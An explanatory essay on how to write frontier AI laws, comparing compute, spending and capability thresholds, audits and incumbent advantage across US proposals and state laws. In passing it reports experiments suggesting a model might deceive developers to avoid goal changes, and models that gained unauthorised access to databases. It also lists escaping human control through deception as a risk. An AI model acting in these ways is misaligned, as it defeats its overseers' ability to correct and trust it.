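# Regulating frontier AI by capability, with audits that do not favour incumbents

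## What frontier AI rules cover and how audits work

Frontier AI regulation consists of laws and proposals aimed at frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Different laws set the threshold at different levels, and the models that count as frontier change quickly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 as examples from March 2025, and newer models have since overtaken all three.

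Frontier models get special rules because they might cause severe harm. Some researchers fear that these models or their near successors could help a person mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, or could escape human control. Experts disagree about how likely this is and how soon it might happen. Bommasani and colleagues described the evidence for these risks in 2025 as incomplete but growing, whereas the harm from scams, bias and privacy violations was already well documented. Those harms often come from ordinary AI systems, so a frontier law leaves most of them to other legislation.

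### Triggers and duties

A law regulating frontier AI must define a trigger, which is the fact that brings a model or developer under the law, and the duties that then apply. These duties might include publishing a safety policy, testing a model before release, reporting accidents, admitting an outside auditor, or obtaining a licence. Legislators can choose the trigger and the duties separately. They could set a low trigger and require only registration, or set a very high one and require a licence.

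A rule's trigger can depend on the company, the model or the use. US workplace-safety rules have a company trigger, partly exempting businesses with ten or fewer employees from keeping injury logs. A model trigger is more like the US limit on lead in children's products, 100 parts per million, which depends on what the products contain, regardless of who made them. A use trigger depends on what the technology is used for, such as hiring or lending.

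In AI policy, a company trigger is usually called an entity trigger, and it might be based on revenue or on spending on AI development. The two main kinds of model trigger are compute triggers, based on how much computation went into making the model, and capability triggers, based on what tests show the finished model can do.

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until its outputs improve. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication. (FLOPS, with a final S, often means operations per second, which is a speed, but a legal threshold needs the total.) US proposals repeatedly use the figure of 10^26 FLOP. Eight billion people each doing one sum every second would need about 400 million years to do that many.

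Legislators like compute as a measure because it is fairly easy to count and developers can estimate it before training begins. It also tracks capability to some degree. Drawing on expert workshops on frontier regulation in 2023, Toner and Fist noted that, for a given type of model, more training compute strongly correlates with more capability. The models that used the most compute at that time cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so a high compute threshold exempted small developers without referring to company size.

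A capability is something a model can do when a competent person tries to get it to, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. It takes further argument to show from a test score that a model is dangerous. Bommasani and colleagues reported that o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists, but a high score on expert questions does not by itself show that a novice could make a virus with the model's help. They also warned that exams written for people may be poor guides to what a model can do in practice.

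Toner and Fist pointed out that people use "frontier" in two senses. Some mean the most advanced models, which change as the field advances. Others mean any model above a certain level of risk, which over time would include models far behind the best. Capability triggers can likewise use an absolute threshold, which is fixed, such as a named dangerous ability, or a relative threshold, which moves with the best models.

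Some developers release open-weight models, publishing the trained weights so that anyone can download, run and alter them. This helps competitors and outside scientists, but the developer may know little about who is using the model or for what, and cannot recall the copies.

### What an audit adds

An audit is an independent check of a developer's claims, practices or compliance against a stated standard. An evaluation might show that a model solved 12 of 50 hacking tasks. An auditor checks whether the developer ran the test properly, whether the tested model is the one on sale, and whether 12 out of 50 supports the claim that the model is safe to release.

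An audit starts from a written standard. The auditor then needs access to whatever the standard concerns, which may be the model, the test records or the staff who made the decisions. The auditor checks the claims against that evidence, repeating some tests where possible, and reports a finding to the developer, the government or the public. The consequences of a bad finding are up to the law. Audits range in depth from reading company documents to hands-on testing.

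Independent audits are hard to secure. Developers test their own models and hire contractors to test them, but Bommasani and colleagues distinguished both from third-party assessment, in which the assessor has no commercial tie to the developer. For any outside test, they wanted the public to know how much time and access the tester had, whether the developer paid, and whether the tester could publish freely. An auditor with no legal right of access also needs the developer's permission. Many companies' terms of service forbid the kind of probing that safety research requires, and in March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates called for legal protection for people who do it.

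In 2023 Toner and Fist thought it was too early to write specific tests into law, because there was no agreed set of tests. They preferred to start by requiring developers to report which assessments they ran, while building up public expertise and a body of outside auditors so that companies would not keep "grading their own homework".

### Where the proposal came from

The idea of regulating AI by capability reached a wide public in May 2023, six months after ChatGPT launched. On May 16, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a US Senate subcommittee. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), he proposed creating an agency to license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities", setting specific tests for dangerous abilities, and having independent experts audit whether models met the stated safety thresholds.

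Senator Jon Ossoff asked Altman how a statute should define its scope. Altman said a compute threshold would be the easiest option, but he preferred capability thresholds, which he thought were harder to write and more accurate. Asked which capabilities he had in mind, he first offered to follow up with the senator's office. When Ossoff pressed him, he named the power to manipulate people's behaviour or beliefs and the power to help create novel biological agents. The proposal therefore had a clear principle but almost no statutory detail. Soon afterwards, Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* concluded that the licensing plan was not ready.

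Six days later Altman and two colleagues, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, put a version in writing. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) called for an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect systems and require audits. It would cover efforts above a threshold of capability "(or resources like compute)". Companies and open-source projects below a significant capability threshold would not need licences or audits. The three set that threshold far above the systems of the day, including OpenAI's own, and compared the risks of those systems to those of other internet technologies.

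Participants in the Senate hearing also worried that such a scheme would create a regulatory moat, a barrier that protects established firms such as OpenAI from competitors. Altman raised part of this concern himself, saying that pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead because a burden his company could handle might be too much for a smaller one. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside him, agreed and also warned of regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the firms it oversees. He said rules might look like action while they "keep out the little players". Senator Richard Blumenthal, the chairman, cautioned that rules can help big firms get bigger, and Senator Josh Hawley said that agencies usually end up under the control of the interests they regulate.

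Critics could also point to Altman's exchange with Senator Cory Booker, who asked whether it was dangerous for only a few companies to be able to build the best models. Altman saw danger in it but also a benefit, since a small number of firms would be easier to watch. That is true, but a regulator could also use it to argue for keeping the number small.

IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, argued that Congress should regulate specific uses of AI rather than the technology itself, with the strictest rules where the risk to people was greatest. Senator Mazie Hirono objected that the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud. Rules triggered by use suit a system built for one job, but the dangerous use of a general-purpose model may be one that the developer never intended and no regulator has listed.

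### Two attempts to draw the line

The first US rule to set a threshold for frontier models was Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. Bommasani and colleagues recorded that it set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP of compute. Developers above the threshold had to report to the federal government but did not need a licence. President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes a 2026 successor, Executive Order 14409, that creates a category of "covered frontier models" but relies on voluntary oversight. The new order encourages developers to give the government access 30 days before public release, and Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported that the text expressly prohibits licensing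 or preclearance requirements.

California's legislature tried to go further in 2024 with Senate Bill 1047. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reported that the bill's main threshold was 10^26 training operations and a cost of at least $100 million, with a separate threshold of $10 million for outsiders who modified a covered model. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), Governor Gavin Newsom said the bill would require developers to put in place safeguards and policies against catastrophic harm, overseen by a new state Board of Frontier Models. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, thought this made the bill sound more demanding than it was, since developers mostly had to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it.

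Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, and nearly all of his reported criticism concerned the trigger. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous or more so. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The first objection supports a capability trigger, based on measuring how dangerous a model is, while the second supports rules that depend on the setting, which is closer to what IBM had asked for.

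OpenAI opposed the bill (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he stressed that ill-considered regulation should not slow American AI down (Fortune, 2025). This fits poorly with the simplest version of the moat charge, that the company wanted heavy rules to shut out rivals. It doesn't refute the charge, because a firm can favour one kind of rule and fight another for its own advantage. Motive is a weak guide here, because a rule OpenAI proposed could be sound or could shut out newcomers whether the company acted in good faith or out of self-interest.

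### Two firms with equally capable models

Suppose a company with 60 employees and $20 million in yearly revenue releases a model, and a company with $200 billion in yearly revenue releases another. Careful testing finds the two models equally able to help an attacker break into a power grid. Should both companies have the same duties?

There seems to be no safety reason to exempt a capable model because its developer is small, since an attacker could do the same harm with it. A revenue trigger could miss a small firm's model, and so could a compute or cost trigger if the firm trained it with little compute or money. This is a realistic worry. Bommasani and colleagues observed that the compute needed for a given level of performance has been falling, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small developer can build a hugely influential model.

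If the required tests and audit cost $2 million per model, the small firm pays 10% of its revenue and the large firm pays 0.001%. (All of these figures are invented.) The capability trigger treats both models the same but burdens the firms very unequally, and the next small firm may decide not to build such a model.

Whether that outcome is a market distortion depends on what the $2 million buys. A rule distorts a market when it changes who enters, grows or wins in ways that its safety purpose does not require. If no cheaper procedure could establish that the model is safe to release, the small firm's difficulty is a necessary result of ensuring safety. But if $500,000 of testing would establish the same thing and the rest pays for paperwork, the other $1.5 million distorts the market in favour of large firms, whether or not they asked for it.

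Exempting small firms would relieve them of the burden without reducing the danger. A legislature could instead keep the duty and change who pays for it, through a public subsidy or a fee that rises with revenue. It would still have to define "small", and headcount is a poor measure. Bommasani and colleagues noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look small by headcount, while a huge company in another industry that is only trying out AI would look large.

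A drafter has to take the questions in order, starting with what triggers the rules. If the trigger is capability, someone must write the threshold and find measurements reliable enough to support a legal duty. The drafter then has to cover cases where the developer lacks full control or is out of reach, such as open weights, models that others have modified, and developers abroad. Once the trigger and duties are written, the drafter can check whether they protect incumbents. The next step is to design the audit, including who chooses the auditor and who pays. The draft can then be tested against real proposals and different kinds of developers.

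## Choosing what brings a developer under the rules

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws with the same compute trigger. A model counts as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, and large companies that train one have heavier duties. John Bailey, who compared the laws in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), thinks mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. The compute trigger has the same problem because its number is fixed in statute.

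A drafter could make the rules apply to a developer based on compute, some property of the company, or the tested abilities of the model. Six questions help to compare these triggers. How closely does the trigger track the danger? Can a developer tell before release whether the law applies? What does it cost to administer? How easily can a company dodge it? How does it affect small firms? How soon does it go out of date?

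### The scope of the three state laws

The California statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers foundation models, which are general-purpose models trained on broad data. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that rewrote New York's RAISE Act, uses almost the same wording in its definitions. Illinois's SB 315 also matches them, according to Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an August 2026 article for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank.

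| Law | Frontier model | Who has the heavier duties | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 training operations | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | Same | Same | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same | Same | Start of 2027 |

The state laws differ more in the duties they impose than in which developers they cover. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* notes that New York gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California gives them 15 days, and that Illinois also requires independent audits.

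In California and New York, the revenue test counts revenue from the previous calendar year, including that of affiliates, which are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share its owner. The compute test counts the compute used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning or other material changes the developer makes. Businesses that only use, host or build on someone else's model are not frontier developers in New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The state also exempts some academic research, as National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* notes.

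If the invented company described earlier, with 60 employees and $20 million in revenue, used more than 10^26 operations to train its model, California would require it to publish a short report giving such facts as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, and to report serious safety incidents. A company with the same kind of model and more than $500 million in revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, and regularly tell the state about risks from its internal use of the model. But if the small company built an equally dangerous model with 9 × 10^25 operations, it would have none of these duties.

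SB 53's revenue threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. New York's legislature first passed a version of its bill that covered developers who had spent over $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models, as described in Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). That test would have covered a company that spends heavily on compute but earns little, which now has only the lighter duties.

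California's legislature expected its definitions to become outdated. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update them. It must consider how early a developer can tell whether the law applies, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains the review as a response to scope creep, as more models cross the compute threshold. But the department can only recommend changes, and changing the threshold takes another act of the legislature. An earlier draft of the bill let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but that power was removed, according to the California Assembly analysis. In November 2026, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) still listed the choice of which companies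 to cover among the design decisions California faced.

SB 53's findings endorse the principles of the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, by Bommasani and colleagues. Two of those principles concern thresholds. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, praised the draft for recognising that AI risks vary, so different policies need different criteria for deciding whom they cover. Their comments, which the Institute for Law & AI published, also agreed that thresholds need updating and warned that fixed numbers are especially likely to become obsolete. The first principle matters a great deal in choosing a trigger. A crude trigger may be good enough for a duty to notify the government, because a developer covered by mistake only has to file an unnecessary form, but it is much harder to defend for a rule that could block a release.

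### Compute as a first filter

The most careful case for compute relies on this difference between light and heavy duties. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argued that regulators should use compute to choose which models to examine more closely, but usually not to decide which safeguards those models need. A developer that crosses the threshold would notify the regulator and test the model, and the test results would determine the safeguards. A regulator could require some precautions from the start, but should be able to drop them if they proved unnecessary.

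Compute is linked to risk through a chain of correlations. Researchers have found that models trained with more compute make smaller errors on their training task, a pattern known as scaling laws. Models with smaller errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm if someone misuses them or if they pursue the wrong goals. People also use more capable models more widely, so a failure does more damage. The link weakens at each step, and Heim and Koessler accepted that compute is a crude guide to capability and an even cruder guide to risk.

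Training compute is a useful threshold mainly because people can calculate it, even before training starts. For example, one Nvidia A100 chip can do 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. Reaching 10^26 operations would take roughly 53,000 of these chips running at full speed for ten weeks. The cloud provider that rents out the chips can check the total without learning how the model works.

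On this view, capability tests do not work as a first filter because they can only be run once a model exists, which is too late. Running good tests is also much harder than adding up chip-hours.

Heim and Koessler also thought compute was hard to game, since a developer who uses less of it will generally get a weaker model. Toner and Fist were more worried. They expected that if strict duties depended on compute, developers would find creative ways of accounting for it, much as people split up payments to stay below the $10,000 at which American banks must report a transaction. Both points can be right, because a developer can report less compute than it used without weakening its model.

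### What has weakened the case for compute

Heim and Koessler wrote before reasoning models became common. These models work through a problem at length before they answer, and they often do better when they can use more computing power for this. That computation happens after training, so it doesn't count towards the 10^26 threshold. OpenAI's o1, from September 2024, was an early example. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, noted that a much smaller version, o1-mini, could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly fell below the threshold.

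Training has also changed. Developers first pre-train a model on a huge body of text, then improve it in post-training, for example by rewarding good answers (reinforcement learning). In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training compute, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total and developers repeat it many times. Yet they also cited estimates that post-training improvements, which used little compute, could be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that by mid-2025 industry observers put post-training at 10% to 20% of total training compute.

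California and New York count operations from both pre-training and post-training, which can change who is covered. Suppose pre-training takes 9 × 10^25 operations and post-training makes up a fifth of the total. The total is then about 1.1 × 10^26, which is over the threshold, while pre-training alone would be under it.

Some compute is harder to count. If a training run crashes and restarts from an earlier point, should the repeated work count twice? Should the total include compute that one model uses to write training data for another, or compute used by a model that keeps learning after release? Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that each question has several reasonable answers, so states might choose different ones and a model could be covered in one state and exempt in the next. The California and New York definitions do not mention compute spent on making training data, but the recital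 to the EU's AI Act that Heim and Koessler quote includes it.

Distillation creates another gap because a developer can train a small model to imitate a large one and get much of its ability at a fraction of the cost. Maldonado observes that models with identical capabilities may therefore come under different rules. New York's original bill covered distilled models, but the March 2026 amendments removed that coverage.

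The best model isn't always the one trained with the most compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5. A regulator ranking the two by training compute could therefore put the newer and better model second, although one pair of models from one company doesn't show that compute has stopped mattering.

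Some capable models fall below the threshold, but many others will exceed it. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year, so the largest training run grows tenfold in about 20 months. No model on the market had crossed 10^26 when the Biden administration adopted that threshold in 2023. Maldonado reports that xAI's Grok 3 was the first to cross it, in February 2025, and that Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

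Whether that growth is a defect depends on what the 200 models can do. She treats it as one because legislators meant to cover a handful of systems, but if most of the 200 can help someone make a biological weapon, the law should cover them. Heim and Koessler gave reasons to move the threshold in both directions. Lowering it would make sense because better algorithms get the same ability from less compute. Raising it would make sense if there were evidence that the covered models are fairly harmless, or if the rules began to cover small firms that struggle with the duties. Deciding which reason is stronger requires testing the models, because compute figures can't settle it.

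Missing a dangerous model weakens the case for compute as a first filter more than catching a harmless one does. Second-stage testing can release the harmless model from further duties, but a model that the filter misses never reaches that testing.

### The case for an entity trigger

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a legal scholar, concluded that lawmakers should mainly use companies' characteristics to decide which developers the rules cover. Their argument has four premises.

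A model is a poor unit to regulate because AI products now combine several models with other software, and what they can do depends on the whole arrangement. Dozens of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large one, even if none of them crosses a compute threshold. It is also unclear when a changed model becomes a new one. SB 53 largely leaves that question to large developers, whose safety frameworks must explain how they decide that a model has changed enough to need a new disclosure. Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid the question by requiring regular reports on major new abilities in anything a company is training, storing or running, plus a report before any big decision that might create serious risk.

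Ball and Ramakrishnan think it unwise to base a law's coverage directly on a model's dangerous properties instead of on technical proxies, because experts disagree too much about what those properties are and how to measure them. For example, some experiments suggest that a model might deceive its developers to avoid having its goals changed, but researchers dispute whether the experiments predict real behaviour. Such properties would also probably emerge during training, when they are hardest to detect. Ball and Ramakrishnan see the main purpose of early regulation as finding out about these risks, so they don't want coverage to depend on already understanding them. A capability trigger could also discourage developers from looking for dangerous properties in their models.

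This premise is weaker now than it was in July 2025. Ziosi and colleagues report that models have since found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Legislators can now describe at least one dangerous ability by pointing to actual events. Ball and Ramakrishnan allowed in a note that a law might reasonably cover any developer whose model clearly shows certain highly dangerous abilities, if legislators wrote the clause cautiously.

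Their third premise is that some risks come from how a company behaves, and rules about the properties of models would not cover these risks. For example, a company might guard a powerful training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, fail to vet an employee who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the internal committee meant to prevent both.

Finally, Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that companies change more slowly than models. American law regulates drugs largely product by product, and a drug rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does after selling it. It regulates many banks as institutions, because a failure inside a bank can quickly make a safe product risky. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks. They counted only five to ten companies at the American frontier, few enough for even a generalist legislator to keep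 track of.

The third premise is a good reason to impose duties on the whole company, but it is not enough to justify an entity trigger, because a law could impose those duties with a compute trigger. SB 53 already does so, requiring large frontier developers to cover internal governance, the security of unreleased models and risks from internal use. Ball and Ramakrishnan recognise this hybrid and call it a possible intermediate step. Their case for an entity trigger therefore rests mostly on the difficulty of measuring models and the relative stability of firms.

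### The billion-dollar clause and its weak points

They offer a sample clause that would cover any person or entity that spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Only work on models trained on broad data counts, and it must have the stated or foreseeable aim of matching or exceeding typical human ability across many kinds of task. They suggest that legislators could change the amount or count only spending on compute.

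Spending seems a better measure than revenue, which California uses. A start-up with $2 billion from investors and no customers could train one of the world's most capable models and still count as small in California. The sample clause would cover it even before the model existed, because planned spending counts. But regulators would have to decide what counts as AI research. A company might argue that half its engineers work on ordinary products, or that its new data centre is for serving customers rather than for training.

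A company could also split its research among several subsidiaries so that none spends $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long handled such tricks. Banking regulators treat companies under common control as one, and labour law has a similar test for businesses that operate as a single enterprise. With so few companies at the frontier, a sudden reorganisation would also be easy to spot. Their reply is convincing, but their sample clause doesn't mention related companies, so anyone copying it should add something like California's affiliate rule.

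Ball and Ramakrishnan also discuss a more serious objection, that dangerous abilities might spread until models well behind the frontier could help many people build biological weapons. An entity trigger set at $1 billion would then miss most of the developers of such models. They answer that the leading companies would still create special risks and need their own rules, but admit they have no very good answer on how to regulate everyone else. They consider strict limits on possessing powerful models, but fear these would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They favour heavy spending to make critical infrastructure harder to attack.

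California's legislature has put off the same problem. SB 53's findings say that the law aims to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but that their models may pose catastrophic risks in future, when more legislation may be needed. The state may be slow to learn of those risks, because developers don't have to report safety incidents involving models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The statute only encourages frontier developers to report incidents with their smaller models.

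### Defining the frontier by capability

Maldonado wants Congress to replace fixed compute thresholds with a definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks that these laws address. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, would write the definition in consultation with industry and update it regularly. She argues that the compute definition has no strong technical basis, imposes paperwork on developers of harmless models, and lets risky models escape regulation. She cites the EU's AI Act as a precedent because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models.

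Her criticisms of compute are largely sound, and a capability trigger is the most directly connected to the danger. It would cover a distilled model or a reasoning model that needed little compute to train.

But she leaves the definition to the agency, naming no ability or test score that would bring a model under the law. She also wants the definition to identify the models that create exceptional risks and to cover relatively few models, two aims that can conflict. If dangerous abilities become common, a definition that covers only a few models will leave dangerous ones out. Congress would have to tell the agency which aim takes priority.

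The timing problem that Heim and Koessler raised also remains. SB 53 directs California's officials to prefer definitions that a developer can apply early and simply and that outsiders can check. Compute and spending both meet those standards well. A capability test is hard to apply early or simply, and outsiders can check it only if they can get access to the model.

### Comparing and combining the triggers

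| Test | Compute | Entity | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the risk | Loose, and looser since reasoning models | Loose for any one model, closer for risks from company conduct | Closest, if the tests are good |
| Known before release? | Yes, usually before training | Yes, from accounts and budgets | Only after testing a trained model |
| Cost of administration | Low, but rising as counting gets harder | Fairly low, with few firms to check | High, because it needs expert testers |
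| Ways to game it | Creative counting, distillation | Splitting or relabelling spending | Weak testing |
| Effect on small firms | Spares them while compute is expensive | Spares them by design | Covers them if their models are dangerous |
| How fast it ages | Within a few years | More slowly, though budgets also grow | Slowly for a fixed danger, constantly for a moving frontier |

The triggers that are easiest to apply are also the least direct measures of danger, so most proposals combine them. How they do this matters as much as the thresholds they set. California's heavier duties apply only to a company that exceeds both 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, so a company can avoid them by staying under either threshold. Applying the duties to companies that exceed either one would prevent this, but would also bring in more companies that pose little risk.

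For light duties such as registration and incident reporting, it seems better to cover developers that meet either a compute or a spending threshold than only those that meet both. A law could cover any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A company can check in advance whether it meets either threshold, and a reasoning model that falls below the compute threshold would still be covered if its developer spent enough. Including a harmless model adds little burden as long as the duties stay light.

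The more demanding duties, such as special safeguards or limits on release, need evidence about what the model can do. This is close to Heim and Koessler's two-stage plan, except that the first stage also counts spending, to catch some of the developers that compute thresholds now miss. Only a capability clause can reach the 60-person company with a cheap and dangerous model. Its owners may not know that the clause applies until someone has tested the model, so the clause must specify who runs the test and when.

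## Writing a threshold based on capability

A capability trigger must name an ability, set a level, and give someone the power to decide whether a model has reached it. Drafters have five main ways to do this. A law can name a dangerous ability, measure how far a model is behind the best models, or rely on tests that an expert body keeps up to date. It can also leave the tests to a security agency that keeps them secret, or presume from a model's training compute that it is capable unless the developer proves otherwise.

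### Naming a dangerous ability

An absolute threshold describes an ability that brings a model under the rules, however many other models share it. A simple version might read:

> A covered model is one that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in widely used software without human help, when its safeguards are off and it has the tools a skilled attacker would have.

Without the words about safeguards, a company could argue that its model is exempt because it refuses to hack anything. President Biden's 2023 order addressed this problem in a definition that is less well known than its compute threshold. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* recounts that the definition covered models that performed very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as making it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating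 powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. It included models with safeguards and models that could easily be modified to perform such tasks. But nobody could apply this description with much certainty, and the order's reporting duties used the compute threshold as a placeholder until the Department of Commerce could write technical conditions.

The companies such a law would cover already set absolute thresholds for themselves. OpenAI has two levels, High for models that could make existing routes to severe harm much easier and Critical for models that could open up new ones. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers help with known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that capability thresholds were the most common type in developers' safety policies.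 The Forum, an industry body founded by four leading developers, saw them as a compromise between compute thresholds and limits on risk itself. A limit on risk would be more direct. Aviation regulators set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, but AI regulators have no comparable accident records to work from.

The main weakness of an absolute threshold is that its key words need interpreting. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 reported that the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers, yet the company judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. A company can settle such doubts for itself, but a statute has to specify who decides, and whether the regulator must show that a model has the capability or the developer must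 show that it doesn't.

A clause about "help" must also specify a baseline for comparison. The Forum describes a newer kind of threshold, based on outcomes, which a model crosses if it could "uniquely enable" a particular attack. Interpreted strictly, this threshold would exempt a dangerous model once another model offered the same help, so each release would make the next one easier to exempt. A drafter can avoid this by setting the baseline at what a person could do with a search engine and textbooks but no AI model.

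### Measuring the distance from the best models

A relative threshold needs no list of dangers. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of benchmarks, which are standard tests. The Frontier Model Forum's definition, which they quote, covers a model that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. A clause based on these definitions might read:

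> A covered model is a general-purpose model whose index score on its release date is higher than the best score any model had achieved twelve months before.

A twelve-month rule could, for example, cover every new model that beats the best score from a year earlier on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The best score was 150 in September 2025 and 167 in September 2026, so in September 2026 the rule would cover every new model scoring above 150.

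Suppose a developer is four months behind the leader. By Epoch's estimates, the best score grows by 14 to 15 points a year, so the developer's model would score about 5 points below the leader's, or about 162. The twelve-month rule would easily cover that model, but a shorter window might not.

| Window | Approximate threshold | Does it cover a model scoring 162? |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve months | 150 | Yes |
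| Six months | 160 | Yes, narrowly |
| Three months | 163 | No |

The six-month and three-month thresholds in the table assume steady progress, but the best score jumps when a company releases a better model. If it had stood at a hypothetical 158 all summer and then jumped to 167, the three-month threshold would have been 158 and would have covered the model after all. The trend is also slightly off over the full year. Subtracting the trend's 14 or 15 points from 167 gives 152 or 153, but the actual score was 150. A law should therefore use the recorded scores. It should also name the edition of the index, because Epoch's tables have put OpenAI's o1 at 142.3 and later at 142.7, and a few tenths of a point could decide a case near the threshold.

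A short window limits the duties to a few leading developers, but it is easy to escape by waiting. Under a three-month rule, a developer two months behind could avoid the duties by holding its model back for a few more weeks. The choice of window matters most for open-weight models, which usually trail the best closed models by some months.

A more serious weakness is that the threshold rises whether or not the danger has gone away. In October 2027, the twelve-month threshold will be at least 167. A new model scoring 165 would then be exempt, although the law would have covered a model with the same score a year earlier. An attacker could do as much harm with the new model as with the earlier one, unless defences had improved.

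Brundage and colleagues warn that a time-based definition could instead cover very few systems if general scores stopped rising quickly. If the best score rose only 2 points in a year, for example, a model 3 points behind the leader would be exempt. They offer their definition mainly for research and policy discussion, and want any legal threshold to be changeable.

Relative thresholds make most sense when the worry is that the newest models will do something nobody expected. *Legal Considerations* compares this to American chemicals law, which treats a substance as new until it appears on a list kept by the Environmental Protection Agency. A frontier law could likewise lift the special duties on a model once regulators understood it. That is a better reason to lift them than the passing of twelve months, but regulators would need a procedure for deciding when they understood a model well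 enough.

California's legislature briefly considered tying the comparison to a particular year. The version of SB 1047 that the state senate passed in May 2024 had the usual threshold of 10^26 operations but also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. This would have covered efficient models without letting the threshold rise over time. But no developer had trained a model with that much compute in 2024, so there was nothing to compare later models with. The final bill dropped the comparison and added the $100 million cost test. A model had to meet both the compute and cost tests, so one that cost less to train could no longer be covered, however capable it was.

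### Why a general score is a weak guide to a specific danger

An index averages many abilities, so two models can have the same score for different reasons. If two models both score 155, one might be excellent at writing software exploits and mediocre at everything else, while the other is good at law, medicine and languages. A law aimed at cyberattacks should treat them differently, but it can't distinguish them by index score alone.

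Specialised models are harder to cover because, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge, a system trained on certain kinds of data might be dangerous in one field and still do badly on general benchmarks. Biden's order partly allowed for this by setting a separate compute threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of the general figure. Brundage and colleagues suggest doing the same for capability, so that a model would be covered if it crossed either a general threshold or one for a particular type of risk.

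The Frontier Model Forum's definition compares models by conventional benchmarks "or high-risk capability assessments", but doesn't specify what happens when the two give different results. A statute could resolve this by covering any model that meets either test, though it would then include some models that are capable but fairly harmless.

### Letting an expert body choose the tests

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026 that a new American standards body should define the frontier. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis suggested that a model would count as "Frontier-class" if it reached certain scores on benchmarks that the body chose and regularly updated. A statute might put it this way:

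> A covered model is one that reaches the required score on any test on the Board's current list. The Board shall review the list every three months.

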